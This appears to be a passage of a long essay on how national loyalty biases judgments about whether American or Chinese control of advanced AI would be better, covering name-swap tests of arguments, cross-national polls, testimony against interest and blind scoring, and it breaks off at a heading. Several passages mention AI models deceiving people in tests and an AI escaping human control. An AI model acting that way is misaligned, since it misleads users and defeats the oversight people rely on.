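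Outsiders can also be unsure whether American or Chinese control of advanced AI would be better. In the same online discussion, one participant expected a Chinese system to share wealth more fairly, others trusted American courts and elections more, and another said the debate over American motives left them "really uncertain" which would be better. A few volunteers on one website can't show what most people outside the two countries think.

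Critics object that a rational person should settle on a single number. The philosopher Adam Elga argued for this in 2010 with a pair of bets. One bet pays $15 if the claim about A is true and costs $10 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. With a range from 31% to 92%, neither bet is clearly worth taking, so the Ohioan could refuse both, even though together they would earn her $5 whether or not the claim is true. Someone with any single credence would take at least one of them.

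The Ohioan could avoid the loss by considering the bets together. It also isn't obvious which single number she should choose. The middle of her range is 62% if she averages the probabilities, but about 70% if she takes the geometric mean of the odds. If she chose one, her answer would be definite, but it would come from the method of averaging rather than from anything she knows about the two countries.

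A fairer criticism is that ranges can be as wide as one likes. Anyone can escape an unwelcome conclusion by claiming not to know how biased they are, and no evidence would change a range of 0% to 100%. Evidence can change the Ohioan's range, though. If a citizen of B with no reason to flatter the Ohioan's country conceded the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 3 as before, the whole range would move above 50%, to between 58% and 97%. Strong evidence against the claim could instead put the whole range below 50%.

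### People have to act anyway

Governments can't wait for philosophers to settle whether a policy does good or harm. An official has to approve or refuse a shipment of AI chips by some date, and doing nothing is also a decision. Many people would say a patriot's best guess is better than no guess.

They are right that she has to choose, but having to choose doesn't give her any more evidence. A surgeon who must operate tonight knows no more about the tumour than if she could wait until Monday. The official can act on a judgment she is 55% confident in, as people often do, but she has no grounds for telling the public, or a Brazilian minister, that she is sure.

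She can also act for other reasons. If her job is to protect her own citizens, she may refuse the shipment because it threatens them, and say so, without claiming that refusing is best for humanity. Her claim is about her own citizens, so uncertainty about the whole world's long-run future doesn't directly weaken it.

Most decisions also have smaller stakes than the debate suggests. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that people rarely face a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is whether China gets there 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. Smaller stakes don't make it clearer which option is better, because if the official doesn't know whether a lead is good, she doesn't know whether three more months of it are good either. But they do make other considerations relatively more important, such as what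 the policy costs or whether it would wreck talks on preventing accidents, and she may be far more confident about those.

Doubt can also be a reason to investigate. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence worries someone but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person still has a practical reason to do something about the worry. The official might pay for a study before the next licence comes up for renewal, or ask someone with no stake in either country to read her reasoning. This would be most useful when her range straddles 50%, because a modest piece of good evidence could then change what she does.

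## Which arguments for one country's lead survive when the names are swapped?

In March 2025 a member of an online forum for effective altruists noticed that many Americans in the movement wanted the United States to develop AGI before China. The member asked whether they had evidence for this or whether it was "patriotism in disguise", and imagined an open-minded Chinese citizen who might make these points:

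- Over the past 30 years the Chinese government has done more for its citizens than the American government has for its own. The imagined citizen grew up in a village without electricity and is now a software engineer.
- China still aims at a wealthy communism, so it would be readier to look after workers who lose their jobs to AI.
- American courts treat companies as legal persons, which could give political influence to companies that AI systems run.
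- China is ahead in using AI to govern.
- Americans built their country by exterminating people with simpler technology, which is what everyone fears AI will do to humanity.

The member later admitted these points were oversimplified. People from several countries replied, including an Indonesian, an Australian and a Hong Kong Chinese writer living in Britain. Their arguments are useful for a name-swap test, though they can't replace a poll.

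The test is to state the general premise an argument needs without naming a country, apply it to the other side, and ask whether the person who made the argument accepts the result. An argument can pass even if it favors one country. "Governments that imprison their critics should not control advanced AI" counts much more against China than against the United States, and an American can fairly use it if she would say the same of an American government that imprisoned its critics. If she drops the premise or invents an exception once it counts against her own side, she fails the test and needs a different argument for her conclusion.

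The argument about corporate legal personhood applies to both the United States and China. As one person replied, Chinese companies can also own property, sign contracts and be sued, so if legal personhood becomes dangerous once AI runs companies, it is dangerous in both countries. The countries differ more over political speech, including speech by companies, and the same person counted free speech as an American advantage.

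The argument from growth depends on the premise that a government whose people have gained the most in recent decades should lead the world. One participant thought that China had grown mainly because its government stopped doing terrible things. Another found this too dismissive, since such reforms can fail, as Russia's did. A third pointed out that Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast, at first under right-wing dictatorships. By the same premise, South Korea's generals should have led the world, and few admirers of China's growth would accept that. How a government treats its own citizens may also be a poor guide to how it would treat people in other countries, such as Brazil.

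### Do past atrocities predict future ones?

Participants on both sides assumed that a government with atrocities in its past is more likely to commit them in future. These are the main examples they gave:

| Where the acts took place | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| At home | The Great Leap Forward, the one-child policy, the repression of the Uyghurs | Slavery, the extermination of native peoples, the internment of Japanese Americans |
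| Abroad | None | Support for mass killings in Indonesia, the toppling of elected leaders in Congo, Iran and Guatemala, the war in Iraq |

A participant who favoured the United States compared the two countries' conduct at home and thought that nothing America had done, except perhaps slavery, was as bad as the Great Leap Forward. The Indonesian writer compared their conduct abroad and concluded that America's crimes against the rest of the world might be worse than China's. In 1965 the United States supported General Suharto, who went on to rule Indonesia as a dictator, and at least 500,000 people died in massacres of supposed communists.

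Each writer could reach the conclusion they wanted by choosing a row. The cell is empty partly because no participant mentioned that China backed the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia or invaded Vietnam in 1979.

They also disagreed about whether to judge governments by their intentions. One argued that the Great Leap Forward was an enormous mistake made with good intentions, and so is weaker evidence about future conduct than America's cynical policies in South America. Another replied that a government that causes great harm by accident may well do it again. Either rule passes the test if someone applies it to every government. For example, an American who excuses the Vietnam War as a well-meant error has to consider the same excuse for Mao.

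For advanced AI, both rows of the table matter. A government's record at home shows how it treats people who can't easily resist it. If AI gave one country overwhelming power, foreigners couldn't easily resist it either, and they wouldn't even be citizens.

In another online discussion, someone who was neither American nor Chinese thought that the United States was more violent than China, then wondered whether this was only because it was more powerful. If so, China's restraint abroad is weak evidence of what it would do with advanced AI. Americans may welcome this explanation, but it also implies that the United States intervened abroad because it was strong, and advanced AI would make it stronger. The premise that countries use the power they have holds when the names are swapped, and it is a reason not to give either country a very large lead.

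One argument for an American lead has no Chinese equivalent. For a few years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to conquer the world. China has never had such an advantage, so nobody knows what it would have done. This is evidence in America's favour, but it also raises a problem for the case for racing. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. He infers that it probably wouldn't attack China either, and therefore that a modest lead in AI would achieve little. Supporters of an American lead who praise America's past restraint need to explain how the lead would make China back down.

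### Concentrated power is dangerous

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), made the best-known argument for a lead by democracies. It has roughly these steps:

1. AI will make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which helps autocrats, and there is no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy by itself.
2. Democracies therefore need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.
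3. A coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
4. It should use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
5. As more countries join, its rivals will eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

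Amodei calls this an "entente strategy". He hopes it could lead to a world where democracies keep the upper hand, which he calls an "eternal 1991" after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The general premise is that nobody should have overwhelming AI without being accountable to others. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), applies this to his own side. He ranks the actors he fears most, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to include as the head of one. He says he has no animus towards China and puts its government first because the country combines ability in AI, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Any country with those three features would top the list, so this part of the argument survives swapping the names.

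He also thinks democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei's reasoning weakens the case for democracies more than he acknowledges. Democratic safeguards work partly because a government needs many people to carry out its orders, and some of them will refuse. He points out that AI tools need few operators and that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. If he is right, the difference between a democracy and an autocracy will shrink as AI improves.

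American checks on power still look stronger than Chinese ones, though a dispute in 2026 is a reason to trust the American ones less than Amodei did in his 2024 essay. According to an essay posted online that June, the White House tried to harm Anthropic after the company refused to help the US military with domestic mass surveillance. But Anthropic could refuse in public, and staff at rival companies could support it. A Chinese company that refused Beijing's security services would be taking a much greater risk.

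Step 4 is harder to swap. Suppose China led a coalition with military superiority over the United States, and offered to share its AI with countries that helped spread its political system, until Americans were better off giving up. Most Americans would call this an ultimatum. Amodei could reply that his coalition is different because it would be spreading democracy. That is a respectable answer, but it makes the strategy depend on the value of democracy, not on a general objection to one side dominating the world. A Brazilian might accept it, since Brazil is a democracy and could join, but a Vietnamese official has less reason to.

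The Hong Kong Chinese writer, who had friends and relatives on both sides of the city's 2019 protests, pointed out that democracies can collapse too, and that the future is very long. To use invented figures, a system with a 99% chance of surviving each period has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 periods in a row, and a system with a 99.5% chance has about a 10% chance. Even the sturdier system will probably fail. The same calculation applies to a democracy that might elect a tyrant and to a benevolent autocracy whose next ruler might be cruel. An American lead therefore can't be expected to stay democratic indefinitely unless AI makes democracy more stable, and AI could also make a dictatorship more stable.

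### Whose values would spread

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) quotes the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, who warned that China would program AI with Chinese values and wanted to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". Swapping the names turns her plan into the one she warned about. Sinema could answer that American values are better, and she may be right, but she would have to defend that claim.

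Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, also wants American values to prevail, but he doubts that winning a technical race would be enough to spread them. American engineers designed the internet on libertarian principles, yet China turned its part into a tool for surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. He concedes that American AI may do more to erode American values than to support them, for example through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation.

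In October 2025 a non-American writer published an essay asking whether their preference for a US lead was "just selfish", since they had many American friends and felt closer to American culture. The writer first discounted some familiar arguments for a US lead. China's government might relax its censorship once AI had made rebellion impossible, though the writer was far from confident of this, and a planned economy might work much better with superintelligent planners. The writer expected people to live fairly well under Chinese leadership but thought such a future would miss most of the moral progress an open society could make.

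Part of this argument assumes that the culture where one's own moral views are most common should lead. The writer noted that concern for animals and distant future generations is more prominent in the West. Someone in Chengdu could use the same premise to recommend Confucian ethics, and the writer would presumably not accept that. The examples are also selective. One commenter observed that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West too. Another then cited an online survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans.

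The writer could have relied on a better premise, that societies improve their values when people can argue about them freely. This premise survives the swap because it would count against the United States if that country silenced dissent, and in favour of China if China stopped doing so. The essay gives the example of Taiwan, which shares much of its cultural heritage with mainland China but is far more liberal. Because the cultures are similar and the governments differ, the comparison suggests that the objection is to the Communist Party and not to Chinese people. People who value social harmony more than open argument may still reject the premise, and swapping the names can't settle that disagreement.

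American values may also carry a risk. In the earlier discussion of whether Chinese AGI would be worse, one participant preferred American ideals but said that Americans tend to think everyone should live by them, whereas China might be content to let foreigners keep their own customs. If so, an American lead would be more likely than a Chinese one to end with one country running the world.

A participant in the March 2025 debate tried to compare the two governments more systematically by asking an AI system how ideologically fanatical China's government was. The report described China as partly fanatical and partly pragmatic, and the United States under Trump from 2017 to 2021 as polarised but not fanatical. The participant was about 65% confident that it would be better for America to develop AGI first. But the participant had asked the system to investigate China, with other countries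 only as comparisons. Critics added that the American section left out Trump's second term, which had already begun, and did not consider how powerful Americans would behave without the current limits on them. A fair comparison would ask the same question about both governments over the same years.

### Who would be more careful?

Many supporters of an American lead think it would make AI safer because the United States has more safety researchers. One participant asked where China's equivalents of the British and American government safety institutes were, and whether any Chinese company had published a safety plan as detailed as those of OpenAI or Anthropic. In reply, others cited a May 2024 report in which Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems.

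The premise that countries with more safety research will build safer AI is reasonable and applies to both sides, but one supporting example is unconvincing when the names are swapped. The same participant asked whether anyone at a Chinese AI company had resigned over poor safety, as several people have at OpenAI. If a dozen researchers had left DeepSeek and accused it of recklessness, few Americans would see this as a reason to trust DeepSeek. The resignations are better evidence that Americans can speak out than that their companies are careful.

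Some people also suspect that Chinese companies make their models better at lying by training them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. The June 2026 essay looked for evidence of this and found none. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two models from OpenAI, the only American company included, had rates of about 47% and 59%. The comparison covered only openly available models, so it doesn't show how the best American systems would do. Companies in both countries also train their models to handle certain subjects in approved ways.

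The essay's main argument is that China might be more likely to stop an AI that escapes human control, because the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power and an AI it can't command would threaten that. This argument is stronger for readers who have a low opinion of the party's motives. The author, a citizen of a country allied with the United States, also argued that China was already putting other aims ahead of speed. It had turned down advanced Nvidia chips in favour of developing its own, and had publicised court rulings that protected workers from replacement by AI.

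The premise is that rulers determined to keep power will restrain AI that threatens it. American politicians and chief executives also want to keep power, so by this premise they should be careful too. The author doesn't expect them to be, which means the motive isn't enough. Rulers must also notice the danger in time, and the Chinese system may be weak at this. An official who finds a problem may keep quiet to avoid trouble, as the author imagines happened in the Soviet Union before Chernobyl. A ruler who wants to keep power also has a strong reason to build an AI that obeys him, which is what Amodei fears.

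Supporters of an American lead have their own version of this argument, which is that a country far enough ahead can slow down to make its AI safe without losing its lead. The October 2025 essay made this argument but expressed doubt that the United States would slow down. An American who heard a Chinese official promise to slow down once China was safely ahead would ask for proof. If she believes the same promise from her own side without proof, the argument fails the test.

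American companies' conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether the leader would slow down. Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models without adequate safety measures, which makes a promise to slow down harder to believe. But both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter asking for a way to slow down, which suggests they are more willing to do so than the premise's critics expect. The letter asked for an international effort, though, so its signatories don't seem to be relying on whoever is ahead to slow down alone.

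### A race that both sides could lose

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to Amodei's proposal in his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) with an argument meant to hold whatever the reader's geopolitical preferences. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either reaches the finish. He argues that the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

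Tegmark's conclusion depends on his claim that nobody will learn to control AGI in time, not on which country is better, so swapping the names leaves it unchanged. He challenged companies to publish a real plan for controlling AGI. Two years later, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no such plan for superintelligence, which supports Tegmark's premise but doesn't prove that a plan is impossible.

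Mateusz separates the case for racing into four claims:

1. Advanced AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
2. It would be good if the United States got this advantage first.
3. The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Racing is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail, even if its rivals react.

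Only the second argument is about which country deserves to lead, and Mateusz thinks advocates usually assume it without examining it. When the names are swapped in the fourth, it becomes a reason for China to race, which is the reaction that makes racing dangerous. Mateusz also swaps the names himself, writing that his objections would apply equally to the United States and Russia, or to India and Pakistan.

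A numerical example shows how much the fourth claim depends on the other side doing nothing. One participant in the earlier discussion imagined that the risk of an AI catastrophe might be 15% under an American lead and 22% under a Chinese one. If racing raised America's chance of leading from 60% to 90%, the overall risk would fall by 2.1 percentage points, from 17.8% to 15.7%, provided the hurry itself added no danger. If it added more than 2.1 points, racing would make the world less safe even if the participant's estimates were right.

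A Chinese official who believes the opposite, that the risk is 15% under China and 22% under the United States, can do the same calculation. If racing would raise China's chance of leading from 40% to 70%, he also expects that increase to lower the risk by 2.1 points. But when both countries race, neither gets the 30-point increase it expected, and if their efforts cancel out, racing only adds danger. This is true whichever side is right about the two countries.

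The third claim may have become more plausible. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which could widen the leader's advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Drexel doubts that either country will gain a lasting advantage, because Chinese companies tend to trail American ones by only months. He also notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If Amodei is right, each country has more reason to fear the other's lead, and the evidence doesn't favour either of them.

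Critics of Tegmark's essay mostly questioned the balance of risks. One suggested that the disagreement depends on whether losing control of AI is more likely or more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei thinks authoritarian rule is much more likely unless somebody acts to prevent it. Someone who holds that view has a reason to race that Tegmark's argument doesn't remove. But the risk of permanent authoritarian rule has to include rule by an American government that used AI to escape elections, as well as rule by the Chinese government.

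Tegmark proposes instead that countries press ahead with "tool AI", which people can control, while each adopts safety standards in its own interest and holds back AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. He compares this with jet engines, which regulators approve only if the failure rate is extremely low. The United States and China would then push other countries to adopt similar rules. A Brazilian could fairly ask how this differs from the domination that both powers accuse each other of wanting. Tegmark could answer that the rules would bind the two powers first, but Brazil would still have had no say in them.

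Tegmark later wrote that people who work on AI safety had split into two camps, one of which thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for "their in-group" to build it. The person who shared his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, concluded that most of the movement's money and influence was in that camp. Calling the camp an in-group doesn't refute its argument. Tegmark would need to show that its members reject the same reasoning when a rival uses it, as OpenAI's founders did when they applied their case against Google to Musk.

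### Europe and the middle powers

People who distrust both superpowers sometimes want Europe or an international body to lead instead. Swapping the names also tests this seemingly more impartial position. A European might say that the EU should set the rules because it isn't competing to dominate the world. Her general premise is that countries outside that competition are better placed to set the rules, which favors Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia as much as Europe. If she would accept rules written in Jakarta, her argument survives the swap. It also matters whether Europe stays out of the competition by choice or because it is behind, since a weak country's restraint is little evidence of how it would use power.

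In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue for cooperation without putting any one country in charge. They compare global AI competition to a stag hunt, in which each hunter can catch a rabbit alone but can catch the much larger stag only if all the hunters cooperate. Since one country's use of an AI model doesn't prevent another from using it, they think the United States and China have more to gain from trading and from jointly preventing dangerous mistakes than from trying to win. The argument is the same if the two countries' names are swapped.

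Babic and Wong's argument works better for commerce and accidents than for military power. Two countries can both use the same medical AI, but they can't both be militarily superior to each other, and Amodei's coalition is supposed to achieve military superiority. Babic and Wong would have to show either that neither side needs superiority or that the gains from cooperation are worth giving it up.

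They also see a role for middle powers such as Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India. Saudi Arabia wants to become the world's third-largest AI market. Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centres as a threat, though a smaller one than China. So the same country can be a useful counterweight in one argument and a danger in another. Anyone who wants middle powers to share control of advanced AI should say, before knowing which ones will be on her side, whether all of them qualify or only the democracies.

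## What evidence would be least affected by the bias?

Swapping the names weeds out arguments that nobody would accept from the other side, but it leaves factual questions open. Would the Chinese government really restrain an AI it could barely control? Would the United States slow down once it was ahead? The Ohioan has to answer these with evidence, and her loyalty can affect which evidence she looks for, how she reads it and whom she believes. Some kinds of evidence give loyalty fewer chances to interfere:

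| Kind of evidence | What limits loyalty | How loyalty can still get in | Bearing on who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that resolve on a set date | Events decide who was right | Choice of questions | Weak |
| Conduct scored without names | Scorers don't know whom to favour | Choice of criteria | Moderate |
| Testimony against interest | The speaker's loyalty pulls the other way | Choice of which dissenters to quote | Fairly strong if the speaker is well informed |
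| Third-country judgments | The judges belong to neither side | Alliances, trade and news coverage | Direct |

The table lists evidence from least to most affected by loyalty, but the least affected evidence is also the least relevant. A forecast about next year is hard to distort, but it is weak evidence about the next century. A Brazilian's opinion of American leadership addresses the question directly, but it may depend on last month's tariffs.

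### Asking people who belong to neither side

In June 2026, Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States but not China. According to The Next Web, people trusted AI models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust.

A third-country judgment has to exclude each country's rating of its own models, because favouritism would appear there. The remaining ratings slightly favour Japanese models over American ones and are split on Chinese ones. But people may trust Japan partly because it isn't a leading contender and threatens nobody. The poll also asked about models that people use as customers, so it is weak evidence about who should control advanced AI. Respondents could also say they distrusted a model without giving anything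 up, and most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

Outsiders' own feelings can affect their answers, even to questions of fact. Clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, thought China had overtaken the United States in AI capability. Futurism names the other four as Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China. People there might know Chinese technology better than Britons do, but dislike of a threatening neighbour could also explain their answers.

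General ratings of the two countries show the same problem on a larger scale. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, report on surveys of 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. A few of the results show how varied the outsiders are:

| Favourable view (%) | United States | China | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
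| Canada | 33 | 44 | Neighbour and ally of the US |
| Mexico | 40 | 59 | Neighbour of the US |
| Japan | 50 | 11 | Neighbour of China, ally of the US |
| India | 45 | 23 | Neighbour of China |
| Pakistan | 15 | 90 | Neighbour and partner of China |
| Nigeria | 63 | 78 | Far from both |
| Brazil | 47 | 46 | Far from both |

Canadians, Mexicans, Japanese and Indians all prefer the more distant power, perhaps because they have more to fear from the closer one. Pakistan is an exception, but its main conflict is with India, which is also China's rival.

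Favourability ratings also change faster than the things patriots usually cite, such as courts or political systems. In 20 countries that Pew surveyed every year, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability* links the shift to tariffs, the use of force and volatile American policy. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, three weeks into the 2026 surveys.

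Some of this change may be fair. If one election can alter a country's behaviour that much, it may be riskier for that country to control advanced AI. But a Canadian exporter who has just lost money to a tariff is judging as an injured party. *How Trump is making China great again* (Garton Ash, Krastev and Leonard, 2026) finds that Russians' views of America have softened while more Russians now see Europe as an adversary. Russians presumably care more about how Washington treats Russia than about whether American institutions have improved.

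### Comparing allies with everyone else

Most of America's allies in the survey rate China above the United States, which they would not do if alliances decided these ratings. Of the 36 places surveyed, 17 are NATO members or Asia-Pacific countries with an American defence treaty. China's median lead over the United States is 8 points among these 17 and 15 points among the other 19, a difference of only 7 points.

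Sorting countries by treaty is crude. Israel counts as a non-ally even though 81% of people there view the United States favourably, but moving it to the allied group hardly changes either median. Membership of an AI bloc might be a better test of alignment. The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* describes two emerging camps, the American-led Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and suggests that some countries may join both. Countries that join both or neither would make the best panel of outsiders, but choosing to stay unaligned may reflect an opinion of the two powers.

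A person can also get a different answer by choosing a different question. Australians view China more favourably than the United States, by 31% to 24%. But the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* reports that 28% trust China to act responsibly in the world, three points fewer than trust the United States. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain, more people view China favourably than the United States, yet IE University's *European Tech Insights* finds that a clear majority of Europeans would rather align with the United States. The share who would choose China has risen by 15 points since 2023.

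Outsiders also judge the United States and China differently on their conduct at home than on their conduct abroad, as the participants in the March 2025 debate did. In the median country, 39% told Pew that the US government respects its own people's freedoms, and 26% said so of China's. But in the median of 17 middle-income countries, 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, and 45% said so of China. An American and a Chinese person could therefore each use figures from the same survey to favor their own country.

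An average across countries also depends on how much weight each one gets. The Straits Times' *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions* describes a survey of more than 35,000 people in 34 countries, which the Rockefeller Foundation commissioned in the summer of 2026. It found that 39% were comfortable with the United States taking a leading role in the world and 37% with China doing so. China's figure was 53% in developing countries and 23% in richer ones. This implies that the two groups had about equal weight in the total, but about five in six people live in developing countries. If the countries in the poll are typical, counting every person equally would raise China's figure to about 48%. The sample also included people in China, whose answers are not third-country judgments.

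Many outsiders would prefer neither the United States nor China. In the Rockefeller poll, 61% supported countries working together without either one, and people were more comfortable with Canada (60%) or Japan (58%) as a leader. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) reports that nearly three in four people in the EU want it to "go its own way". RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) found that Singapore residents trusted their own government, universities and military to oversee AI and had little confidence in either great power. If a pollster offers only the two rivals, people may pick one they would not have chosen freely. Fulcrum's *When US Leadership Loses Its Sheen* reports that when Southeast Asian respondents had to choose in 2026, 52% picked China and 48% the United States, after a narrow American lead the year before.

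None of these polls asked outsiders whose control of advanced AI would be best for the world. Pew Research Center asked a related question, whether people trust a country to regulate AI, but the answers varied with people's overall view of that country. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. A better survey would give people in unaligned countries a short, balanced summary of each government's conduct, ask whose control would be best for the world, and allow the answers "both jointly" and "neither".

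Results that go against a country's ties would be the most informative. An American should lose some confidence if, in such a survey, Japanese or Poles preferred Chinese or joint control, and a Chinese person should lose some if Pakistanis preferred American control. Neither would learn much if Japan backed the United States and Pakistan backed China. Existing ratings give an American more to explain than she had in 2023, because even most allied publics like China better. But those ratings mostly measure liking, and a confident Chinese patriot should notice that China is behind the United States on freedom.

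### When someone speaks against their own side

The political scientist Randall Calvert explained in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) why a person might sensibly want advice from a biased source. Suppose the Ohioan is 82% confident that an American lead would be better for the world and consults a neutral adviser who is right three times out of four. If he disagrees with her, her confidence falls to about 60%. She would favour an American lead whatever he said, so his advice is of no practical use to her.

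She could instead ask a retired American general who nearly always supports his country. He would reject an American lead only 2% of the time if it were better, and 30% of the time if it were worse. His endorsement barely affects her, because she expected it. But if he rejects an American lead, her confidence falls to about 23%, and she should change her mind. There is only about a 7% chance that he rejects it, but no answer from the neutral adviser could have changed her mind.

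*Media Bias and Influence* (2011), by the economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight, examines whether people take a source's leanings into account. It compares American voters' choices before and after newspapers endorsed a candidate in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Endorsements won support for the candidate, but a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat had less effect than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. Likewise, a right-leaning paper's endorsement of a Republican had less effect than one from a neutral or left-leaning paper. Voters seem to have discounted predictable endorsements without being prompted. But they knew roughly where their newspapers stood, while an American reading a Chinese professor's article may have no idea what the professor has to gain or lose by it.

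The evidence least affected by the bias would come from a Chinese expert living in China who prefers an American lead, an American expert who prefers a Chinese or joint one, or a company that says a rival should build the most powerful systems. The closest public example from AI companies is probably the letter in which Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic against the US military, though it endorsed only one of Anthropic's policies.

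Some statements only seem to go against the speaker's interest. The many Americans who told Pew Research Center that China was ahead in AI were not flattering their country, but an official who says the same thing may be asking for a bigger budget. An American chip company that plays down the danger of Chinese AI is arguing for permission to sell to China. Judging such a statement requires asking what the speaker would gain if people believed it.

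People's loyalties also change. A Chinese scientist who emigrated to California ten years ago and now praises American leadership may have a green card, an American employer and old grievances, so his praise matches his present interests. An American who has always disliked his own government gives similarly weak evidence when he says it can't be trusted. The strongest evidence comes from someone who still belongs to the group, has usually supported it, and will suffer for what he says.

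Chinese professors risk much more than American ones by speaking against their government, as Xu Zhangrun's dismissal showed. If one of them publicly opposed Communist Party control of advanced AI, that would be stronger evidence than the equivalent statement from an American. The silence of the others wouldn't show that they agree with Beijing, or that they secretly agree with Washington. Confidential interviews by researchers from a third country might help, although experts who fear their government may not believe the interviews are confidential.

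Anyone can find a few dissenters by looking hard enough. If 2% of 2,000 American specialists would prefer a Chinese lead whatever the evidence, a Chinese newspaper could interview all 40 of them without showing anything about the two countries. Researchers need to survey the whole profession and compare the number of dissenters with the number they would expect anyway. If an American expected 2% of American specialists to prefer joint control and learned that 20% did, she should take that seriously. She should become more confident in an American lead if the same survey, answered anonymously in China, found that 20% of specialists there preferred an American lead.

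### Scoring conduct without the names

Researchers could have people judge AI developers and governments without knowing which one they are judging, as teachers often mark exams anonymously to avoid favouritism. An editor would write up each actor's record without names, places or other obvious clues, and people from several countries would score it against criteria everyone agreed beforehand.

Here is a simple scoring sheet with invented results for two actors. Each item is worth up to two points, with one point for partial success:

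| Conduct over the past two years | Full marks require | Actor X | Actor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Published results of danger tests before every major release | 2 | 1 |
| Outside access | Unpaid outsiders tested the systems and could publish what they found | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents | The actor disclosed every known serious incident within 30 days | 1 | 2 |
| Promises | The actor kept every safety promise that had a deadline | 0 | 1 |
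| Checks on power | A court or regulator could block a use of AI, and the actor obeyed | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 5 |

Actor X wins by one point, but without the last item, checks on power, Actor Y would win 5 to 4. If the organisers chose the items after seeing the records, an American could insist on including checks on power and a Chinese colleague could insist on leaving them out, each with a plausible argument. The organisers therefore have to settle the items and their weights before anyone sees the records. The two colleagues may still disagree, for example if the American sees independent courts as essential to safe AI and the Chinese colleague sees them as one means among several. In that case the organisers could publish both totals to show that the result depends on a disagreement about courts.

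Agreeing on the criteria in advance also forces people to define what evidence would count against their own side. An American who accepts "kept every safety promise that had a deadline" as a criterion can't consistently decide later that promises matter less because an American company broke one.

Scorers may recognise an actor even when its name is removed. An anonymous account of a company that refused to let its country's military use its AI for mass surveillance would be easy to identify. The organisers should therefore ask the scorers to guess who each actor is. If there are two possible actors and the scorers guess right about half the time, the method has worked, but if they guess right 90% of the time, the scores may be no fairer than if the names had been shown. The files could also describe short episodes instead of a whole record, because scorers are less likely to recognise an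 actor from something like a two-week delay in reporting a software fault.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. If the Chinese government hides incidents or an American company keeps quiet about a failure, its file looks cleaner than it should. The organisers could score any item that outsiders can't check as zero. This punishes secrecy even if nothing went wrong, so the rule needs to be in place from the beginning, before either side knows whom it will hurt.

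Some of this evidence already exists. An automated test of whether a model deceives people, like the one in which China's GLM-5 did better than two OpenAI models, applies the same procedure to every model. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, publishes an index in which experts grade AI companies from more than one country, but the experts know which company they are grading. Governments are harder to score than models, since their most important decisions about AI may be secret. The work would also need funding, and the scorers might distrust a project with American or Chinese funding.

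A patriot should pay most attention to scores that her compatriots gave without knowing whom they were scoring. If American scorers gave the American files lower marks than the Chinese ones, an American couldn't blame the result on foreign prejudice. If Chinese scorers gave the American files the higher marks, she should become more confident in the American record. Either result would be about recent conduct on the listed items, so it should affect her view of who would be careful more than her view of whose values should spread.

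### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

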